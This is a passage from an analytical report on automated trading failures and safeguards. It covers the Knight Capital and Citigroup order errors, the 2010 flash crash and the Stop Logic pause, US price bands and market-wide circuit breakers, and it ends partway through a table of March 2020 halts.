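The trading firm Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. The Market Access Rule had applied to it for just over a year when a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened, though it is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

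The router, called SMARS, took in parent orders and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme, beginning that day, for individual investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To turn on the new function, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once turned on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if every server had the new code.

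Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anything activated it.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not have a second technician check the work, and it had no written procedure requiring a second check.

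From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 small customer orders, resulting in over 4 million trades totaling more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%.

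Knight had limits that could have caught the fault, but they did not apply to these orders or could not block them:

- A cap kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, and these 212 were such orders.
- The unexplained shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.
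- The main risk-monitoring screen depended on people to watch it. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. Knight also had no procedures for responding to such an incident or for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It relied mainly on its technologists to find the fault while SMARS kept trading.

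In one attempt to fix the problem, the technologists removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, and it helps if the previous version was sound. But the previous version here contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

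Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then it owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks without owning them. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks, so Knight had to close most of these positions at a loss.

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. Senior staff noticed the position at the opening, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and attempting a repair that increased the rate of loss. At the average rate, it would have lost about $50 million if it had disconnected SMARS after five minutes.

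The average is a simplification, since Knight's losses depended on the prices at which it could unwind the position. Research on trading costs often finds that the price moves roughly with the square root of the amount traded, which makes the total cost rise faster than the amount. On that assumption, stopping halfway through would have cost about $163 million, compared with $230 million at a constant rate. Early minutes would then be cheaper than late ones, so an early stop would save more than the simple formula suggests.

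An automatic limit would have taken effect much sooner than any person could have acted. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted purchases and sales in 45 minutes. At that pace, about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. The account also held other positions, so a firm might not be able to enforce so low a limit, but even a hard limit of $200 million would have taken effect in less than a minute and a half.

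Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group when they breached profit and loss limits. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a market-making desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight had the kind of medium-sized failure that Christiano fears a society may never get, but it drew too narrow a lesson.

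Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given other firms a strong reason to check their routers.

### Citigroup's basket error, 2 May 2022

Nearly ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London company made a typing error that passed through many more controls than Knight had. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the error, and the Prudential Regulation Authority also covers the events of that morning.

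The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the basket's dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size.

The screen should have exposed the mistake by showing the basket's value, but an external data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, close to the number the trader expected. A soft block should also have warned about any basket above $100 million. Because market data was missing, its message instead read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

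A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once and clicked "OK" on another screen showing a remaining total of about $196 billion. An earlier incident described by the Prudential Regulation Authority helps to explain why the trader did this. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a warning and said such pop-ups were frequent because of problems with market data and price limits. Also in 2020, Citigroup's auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

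The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basket the trader intended | not given | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the algorithmic system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
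| Suspended while executing | 242 | $163 billion |
| Left free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold, across 283 of the 284 orders | – | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion before execution began. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that, like the one working for the pension fund, spread its orders over the day to match the volume-weighted average price. It had sold less than 1% of that amount when the trader cancelled it. Its slow schedule probably limited the damage as much as some of the controls did, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

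Selling began at 08:56:40, and within five minutes the MSCI Europe ex UK index was just over 4% below its previous close. The desk that normally monitored internal algorithms had passed its duties to another desk because of planned leave. The stand-in desk did not escalate the 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and spent part of the time calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team was relying on software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped, and followed up four hours later.

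At 09:07 the trader saw on a screen that the desk had a large and rapidly growing short position, meaning it had sold far too much, and after several attempts cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million in just under 14 minutes, or about $3.5 million a minute. Detection took about three-quarters of that time. Citigroup acted fairly quickly once somebody knew what was wrong, whereas Knight saw its position at once but did not know what to turn off.

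Both regulators identified the main missing control as a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm had never extended it to London. That block would have cancelled the whole order but would not have caught smaller errors. A basket ten times too large, for example, would have been worth $580 million and triggered only the soft blocks.

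The FCA also criticised a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved a set percentage since the order began. Citigroup had widened the trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and had not reviewed it since. Citigroup returned the trigger to 5% four days after the incident. A week later it added a basket limit in London and cut the hard limit for each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million.

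The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000. The fines total about £61.6 million, after 30% discounts for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it.

The incident was an accident, but the FCA noted that a basket limit also reduces the risk of deliberate misuse of the order system. Unlike a soft block, a hard block works even against a trader who wants the order to go through, provided the trader cannot change its setting.

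### How well firms comply

FINRA's inspectors still find similar weaknesses. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, changed them during the day without approval or failed to reverse temporary increases. Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks, a gap similar to the one in Knight's 9.5% cap. Others ran several separate control systems without checking the combined total, or let an exchange set their limits. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem.

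In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against RTS 6. It covered ten firms of different sizes, according to *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* in the trade publication Global Trading. The FCA found better governance than in its 2018 review, but material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and the detection of market abuse. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, which are formal commitments to fix problems, with two firms.

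Part of the improvement was in the firms' own assessments, and Knight's history is a reason for caution about those. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff and its business and technology units concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A timed live exercise in which staff had to stop a malfunctioning program would be better evidence.

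An EU-wide ESMA review found that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). Having such controls is a low bar, since Citigroup had many of them in 2022. In February 2026 ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national supervisors on areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. The briefing gives specific guidance on hard and soft blocks, according to the law firm Linklaters in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Under the briefing, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm can disconnect an algorithm without such an explanation, but would need one to judge whether the algorithm was safe to switch back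 on.

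## The crash of 6 May 2010 and how it was stopped

The controls described so far stop a firm whose software has gone wrong. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The software that set off the fall was doing what its users had asked, and investigators did not trace the fall to any faulty program. In the futures market, the fall ended when an exchange's computers stopped matching orders for five seconds. The main account of the afternoon is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff.

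### A falling market with few buyers

Prices had been falling since the morning. The European debt crisis had made investors nervous, the cost of insuring against a Greek default was rising, and money was moving into safer assets, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The agencies' staffs considered the day's losses up to shortly after 2:30 p.m. New York time significant but not extraordinary.

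The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its holder gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, so with the index near 1,100 one contract carried about the same risk as $55,000 of shares. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator, where no firm has a formal duty to keep quoting prices. At the start of the day, traders had standing orders to buy about $6 billion of contracts. By 2:45 p.m. they had only $58 million, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

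### The sale of 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. If share prices fell, its profit on the futures would offset some of the loss on the shares it owned. Traders had made hedges of similar size before, but this one produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

The company used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The pension fund's program described earlier follows the market's usual volume through the day, but this one followed actual volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800. If volume doubled to 40,000, the target rose to 3,600, even if volume had doubled because other traders were rushing to exit their positions.

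High-frequency firms and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares in the same index or exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) that track it. This passed the selling on to the stock market.

The intermediaries could take on few additional contracts. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade on 3–6 May to calculate how much each kind of trader held. Together, the high-frequency firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts during those four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the excess.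 They probably included many arbitrageurs, who could carry larger positions because they were selling shares at the same time.

After buying for about nine minutes, the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell further. They then traded rapidly with one another, which the staffs called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, explained in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that much of the day's volume was positions moving back and forth within seconds, while the large sale needed buyers who would keep the contracts.

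This trading also led the selling program to sell more. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so 27,000 contracts of trading would call for about 2,400 more sales over the next minute, twelve times the number the high-frequency firms had bought on net. Because of the one-minute lag, most of those sales would have come after the pause.

### The five-second pause

In the last half second of its fall, at about 2:45:28, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, or 1.2%, as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), written when he was CME Group's chief executive. The last six points of the drop took about five milliseconds, as about 400 contracts were sold through stop orders, which sell only once the price falls to a chosen level.

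One stop order can trigger another. Suppose the price is 1,062 and traders have stop orders to sell at 1,061, 1,059 and 1,057. If few people are buying, sales from the first group may push the price to 1,059, which triggers the second group, whose sales push it to 1,057. CME's Stop Logic function pauses trading if such a chain would carry the E-mini outside a set range, which in 2010 was six points in either direction.

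The pause lasted five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during it, but the exchange executed none. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it did at the start of each trading day. The E-mini had fallen to 1,056.00. It reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes.

The auction matters as much as the delay. In continuous trading, when 1,100 contracts arrive in half a second and buyers want barely that many, the last sellers get whatever price remains. An auction collects orders for a few seconds and sets one price for them all, so sellers can reach everyone who offers to buy in that time. Those few seconds were ample time for firms that revise their prices many times a second to return, but not for a person to find out why the market was falling.

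The pause did not stop the fund's program. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Prices then rose even as it sold the other 40,000 at more than twice that rate, finishing by about 2:51.

It is harder to say how much the pause contributed to the recovery. The E-mini's price began to recover when trading resumed, which is strong evidence that the pause helped, but this is one case, and the exchange that ran the pause function, Stop Logic, was promoting it to other markets. SPY, a large exchange-traded fund on the same index, had no such pause and began to recover at nearly the same moment. Arbitrage may have spread the recovery from futures to SPY, or prices may have fallen far enough to attract buyers in both markets. Stop Logic had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. Comparing those episodes with equally sharp falls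 that did not trigger it would better test the pause's effect.

### Why single stocks kept falling

The stock market had no coordinated equivalent. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell just short of 10%, and at that time of day the market-wide circuit breakers would have halted trading only after a 20% fall.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in a stock after a sharp price move, using a mechanism called a liquidity replenishment point. Other venues did not have to slow down with it. Donohue argued that orders bypassed the exchange and went to venues with fewer buyers, and gave three examples. Procter & Gamble hit its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, 83 seconds after the exchange slowed its trading. The consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, 104 seconds after its own slowdown. The third example, the manufacturer 3M, does not fit his argument because, by his own figures,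 it reached its low at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the exchange slowed its trading.

The two regulators' staffs also heard the opposite argument, that the slowdowns brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Both arguments could be right for different stocks. The times for Procter & Gamble and Accenture show that slowing trading on one venue could not stop the price from falling further.

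Meanwhile, many trading firms were cutting back their share trading after safety thresholds in their own systems started to trip, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Firms that usually filled customers' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the public exchanges, adding to the selling there as buyers were leaving.

Some market makers had left stub quotes, prices so far from the market that nobody is meant to trade at them. A market maker that had to quote both sides could meet the requirement with an offer to buy at one cent. Suppose an investor had left a stop order to sell 300 shares of a $40 stock if it fell to $38, with no minimum price. Once the real buyers had cancelled their bids, the order would have been filled at the stub quote, for a penny a share. In the staffs' early sample of cancelled trades, short sales (sales of borrowed shares) made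 up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. Hardly anyone would borrow a share to sell it for a penny, so many of these orders probably came from programs without a sensible price limit.

About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but between 2:40 and 3:00 traders and investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from it. Exchange-traded funds accounted for about 70% of the securities that fell that far. The staffs hypothesized that one reason was that two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for these funds, shortly before 2:40. The rules allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

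In futures, trading stopped for everyone at once, and everyone could still enter orders during the pause. In shares, individual firms stopped trading while the market stayed open, which protected those firms but removed their quotes from the market.

### What software did and what people did

The table separates the decisions people made from those they had left to software. Times are New York time.

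| Time | Event | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | The fund company chooses to sell 75,000 contracts with no price or time limit | People |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts | Software, on the company's settings |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts | Software |
| 2:45:28 | CME pauses the E-mini | A preset rule |
| 2:45:33 | An auction reopens it | A preset rule |
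| As prices fell | Trading firms' systems stop quoting many shares | Preset thresholds |
| After those stops | Firms decide whether to resume, and how | People |
| By 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop | Software and people |
| Afterwards | Exchanges cancel thousands of share trades | People |

People at the firms whose systems had stopped had the most difficult job. The systems' thresholds had tripped because prices had moved too far, but that did not show whether the cause was bad data, a passing shortage of buyers or a real disaster. According to FOW, some firms feared a "cataclysmic event". Staying out was sensible for each firm individually, especially as exchanges might later cancel one of a pair of trades and leave the firm exposed on the other.

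Some firms went back to trading by hand. Doing without the system is the third part of reversal power, and it worked poorly that afternoon because a trader can quote by hand only a handful of the thousands of stocks that the software had been quoting. Most of the buying that brought prices back had to come from firms that switched their software on again.

### The dispute over cause

According to the staffs, a large automated sale came when traders were nervous and buyers were few, fast traders passed the contracts among themselves without holding them, arbitrageurs spread the selling to shares, and the firms quoting share prices withdrew. By mid-May, the staffs had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, though they could not yet rule these out.

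CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the fund's sale. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising.

The first of these figures is weak evidence because it compares about 20 minutes of one trader's selling with a whole day of trading, in which many of the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. A seller can account for 5% of the volume but a far larger share of the selling that needs a long-term buyer. The 5% figure is also consistent with a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles each minute, those sales are 4.5% of the current minute's volume.

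CME's last point is stronger. The market rose even as it absorbed the second half of the sale at more than twice the earlier speed, so the selling cannot explain the crash by itself. It could still have triggered the crash because the market was short of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Huang and Wang in which this happens. Staying ready to trade costs intermediaries money, so they keep too little capacity for a rare burst of selling, and prices must drop sharply to bring in other buyers even though the asset's value has not changed.

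Accounts also differ on how the program traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, which would mean the program waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down itself. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), whose study Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available. This weakens Nanex's defence of the program, but they also argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY, which no single seller controlled, may have broken down that afternoon.

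Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded most often and held little at the end of the day. They then measured, second by second, how those accounts' holdings moved with prices. On the three days before the crash, the accounts tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, while slower market makers did the reverse. During the crash, the slower market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency accounts' pattern did not.

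High-frequency firms' ordinary trading pattern was profitable at slower traders' expense. The firms took a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at a price just before the price rose, then supplied a disproportionate share at the new price. In a falling market, the same pattern means selling to the last buyers at each price before slower sellers can reach them. In an early version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that these firms did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. In a 2014 version, they concluded that the firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading immediately and ahead of everyone else. The published version focuses on the finding that the firms' trading pattern did not change during the crash.

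The finding is limited because the records covered only completed trades, so the researchers could not measure how many offers to buy the fast firms withdrew, though their share of volume fell from about 34% over the previous three days to 29% on the day. The paper is also not an independent check on the staffs' report, which drew partly on the paper's first version.

The statements clearing high-frequency traders and the futures market of blame went further than the evidence. WatersTechnology quoted Paul Zubulake, an analyst at Aite Group, as saying that high-frequency traders were not responsible and that "there was no market manipulation". In 2015 the US authorities brought a manipulation case against a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over his E-mini orders, a case discussed later in this report. CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had concluded in 2010 that the futures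 market did not cause the crash. That is a generous reading, because the regulators' report starts its account of the crash with a sale of futures.

### A rule that was faster than people

None of these accounts credits a person with ending the fall. The final drop took about 500 milliseconds, and a person needs roughly half that time just to press a button when a light comes on. Even someone at the exchange who was watching the price constantly and could stop trading on their own authority would have acted too late.

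The fund's program sold for 13 minutes before the pause, which gave people about as long to stop it as Citigroup's trader took to find and cancel the mistaken basket in 2022. But Citigroup's trader could see that the position was plainly wrong, while the fund's program was doing what the staff had told it to do, in a market that had been falling all day. Other traders could see the buying orders disappear, but they did not know how large the sale was and could not stop it.

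Stop Logic could work without that information because it checked only whether the next stop orders would push the price out of a range that people had chosen in calmer conditions. It did not identify the seller or judge what the index was worth. A false alarm would have paused trading for five seconds. A rule that had to distinguish a panic from a justified fall would have needed the judgment that the trading firms' own staff found difficult.

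The pause gave trading firms time to return, but they still had to choose to buy. They had the money and an obvious reason to do so, because a contract that had traded above 1,140 within the hour was available at about 1,057. CME canceled none of that afternoon's E-mini trades, so the price recovered through new trades, including the fund's sale of its remaining 40,000 contracts.

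## Pausing a stock or the whole market

On 6 May 2010, when one exchange slowed trading in a stock, orders could go to other venues. US regulators and exchanges then began building pauses that would apply on every venue at once. From June 2010, according to the SEC, exchanges stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved sharply within a five-minute window. The pause began only after a trade had occurred at the bad price. In 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands, which block such trades.

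### Price bands for a single stock

The bands operate under an agreement among the exchanges and FINRA, the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan, which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan website gives the current settings. Suppose a company in the S&P 500 opens at $100:

1. Two processors combine prices from all venues. Their software calculates a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. At the start of the day it is the opening price, $100.
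2. The software sets a band 5% either side of the reference price, so no venue may execute a trade below $95 or above $105.
3. The band moves only when a new average is at least 1% away from the old reference price. An average of $99.50 changes nothing. An average of $98.80 moves the band to between $93.86 and $103.74.
4. A burst of selling now uses up the bids, and the cheapest offer to sell drops to $93.86. The stock enters a limit state, which can last 15 seconds. Sellers can go no lower. If buyers take everything on offer at $93.86, or the sellers withdraw, ordinary trading continues.
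5. If shares are still on offer at that price after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on every venue. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.

The 15 seconds help to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a fall that may be justified. If one large order briefly exhausted the buyers, other firms' software has ample time to find the cheap shares and buy them. If nobody wants the stock at $93.86 even then, the band may be holding the price too high. The pause lets the stock reopen at a lower price with a new band around it. The SEC gave this reason for combining the bands with pauses, which it said would accommodate "more fundamental price moves".

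A one-cent bid like the one Accenture's sellers hit in 2010 would now fall outside the band, and the processors would mark it as unexecutable. In one situation, the exchanges left the decision to pause to human judgment. If the best bid falls below the band while the cheapest offer stays above it, nobody can trade, and the listing exchange may declare a pause.

Smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, which is $90 to $110 for a $100 stock. So do exchange-traded funds that trade too little to qualify for the 5% band. If one of these funds multiplies an index's daily moves, the Plan's rules widen its band by the same ratio, according to the SEC, so a fund that doubles the index's moves has a 20% band. Shares priced between $0.75 and $3 also have a 20% band, and for cheaper shares the band is the lesser of 15 cents or 75%. The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for the large companies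 and for any stock at $3 or less.

The bands limit how fast a price can move but not how far. A stock that lost 20% steadily over a whole day would never touch its band, because its reference price would fall with it. That is usually sensible, because a slow fall gives people time to find the cause and trade against it. But the designers assumed that the dangerous moves would be sudden. A later section covers simulations of AI trading agents in which the price bands did not trigger.

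The bands also apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The exchanges plan to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, according to their letter to the SEC. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), temporary bands will cover that session. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* reports that these bands will be 20% and apply from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. A stock with a reference price of $100 could then trade from $80 to $120 overnight, and would still have no band between 4:00 a.m. and the opening.

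### Halting the whole market

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. If that close was 6,000, the thresholds are these:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

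The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index fell to 5,580, recovered after trading resumed, and then fell to 5,580 again, trading would continue unless the index reached 5,220.

A market-wide halt is automatic. The company that owns the index recalculates it every second, and a processor's software checks each value against the thresholds. When the index crosses one, the software sends a breach message, and the listing exchanges halt every stock. Options exchanges then halt as well. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request, gives the fullest account.

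Exchanges have changed the thresholds repeatedly since they introduced the system in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in a day. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to about 12% and 19%. Because share prices rose and the point thresholds changed little, much smaller percentage falls could halt trading. On 27 October 1997 the first halt came after a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day.

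SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low, noting that the Dow had already fallen as far as the first one on 11 days since 1945. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. Those levels were too high to halt trading in May 2010. The current thresholds are a compromise from 2012.

### Interruptions in Europe

European exchanges mostly pause trading in one stock at a time, and the EU has no rule that halts trading in all stocks at once. A typical venue sets a narrow range around a stock's last price and a wider one around the price from its last auction. If the next trade would fall outside either range, the venue switches the stock to an auction for a few minutes. Each venue chooses its own ranges.

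The EU's MiFID II directive requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large, rapid price move. An exchange that provides much of a stock's liquidity must also notify its supervisor when it halts trading, so supervisors can decide whether other venues should stop too. American venues stop together by rule, but European officials would have to coordinate a joint halt while prices were still moving. American thresholds would not have triggered a halt when Citigroup mistakenly sold a basket of European shares in 2022, because the index fell just over 4%.

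A 2024 amendment to the directive requires exchanges to publish the circumstances in which they halt trading and the principles behind their main settings. Publishing the principles without exact thresholds has some merit, because traders learn roughly what to expect but can't aim for a precise number.

### Choices in the design

Whether a rule or a person should stop the market depends partly on how much time there is. In March 2020, CME staff halted stock index futures by hand after hearing of each stock market halt on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had already opened. They took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. That is quick for people who had been warned and were already on the call, but far too slow for a drop like the last one in the May 2010 flash crash. People remain useful where a rule would misfire or have nothing to measure,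 such as when a company is about to announce a takeover.

A threshold set too high misses events such as the May 2010 flash crash, while one set too low halts trading on days when bad news fully justifies the fall. Between 1962 and the 2021 review, the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days, or about once every four years. A 5% trigger would fire more often, including on days when the fall was justified.

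How long a pause needs to last depends on who has to respond. Five seconds can be enough for software, as in the 2010 flash crash. Fifteen minutes also lets people speak to clients, check whether their systems are working and decide whether to buy, though they would rarely have time to find out why the market fell. The exchanges set halts at one and two hours in 1988 and halved them in 1996, reasoning that better technology could deal with large order imbalances sooner.

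Trading halts are hardest to coordinate across different markets and outside regular trading hours. Stock exchanges can stop together, but investors can still trade in futures, in options or abroad. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, says the American rules for shares and futures do not match before the stock exchanges open and calls for closing this gap. Markets that stay open during a halt still provide useful prices, but those prices may come from a few anxious sellers.

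### 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the bands came on Monday 24 August 2015, after worries about China's economy set off a worldwide fall in shares. By the opening, SPY was more than 5% below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen to its own 5% limit, so investors could not use it to judge how much further shares were likely to fall.

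The bands then triggered halts all morning. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts, in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly exchange-traded funds), though the figure probably covers ordinary shares as well. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate, cited by SEC Commissioner Luis Aguilar, of more than 1,000 halts in funds, or about 85% of the day's total, which implies a total of roughly 1,200. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading at the time, so there would probably have been more halts under today's rules.

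Funds were hit hardest because their prices depend on the prices of the shares they hold. A market maker uses those prices to estimate what a fund is worth, and when it buys the fund, it usually sells the shares to protect itself. If some of the shares have not opened and others are paused, it cannot do either reliably, so it lowers its bid or stops bidding. The fund's price then falls to the bottom of its band even if the shares have fallen much less. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

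Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Investors would expect these funds to be the easiest to price, which suggests that the pauses had more to do with that morning's shortage of usable prices and buyers than with anything peculiar to the funds. However, the study covers only one morning, and correlation with the index may also reflect who was selling.

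The market-wide breaker did not trip, because the S&P 500 fell by less than the 7% that triggers it. Investors instead faced more than a thousand separate pauses, each with its own reopening. Differences in when and how exchanges responded made things worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). The exchanges later aligned their procedures, and the index company began calculating the S&P 500 from prices across all venues.

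Other fixes took longer or were never made. In February 2020, the exchanges removed the double-width bands at the opening. They also proposed moving almost all exchange-traded products into the 5% tier, which currently includes those with more than $2 million in average daily trading, but the SEC declined (Federal Register, 2024).

### March 2020

In March 2020, as Covid spread, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt four times in eight trading days.

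| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

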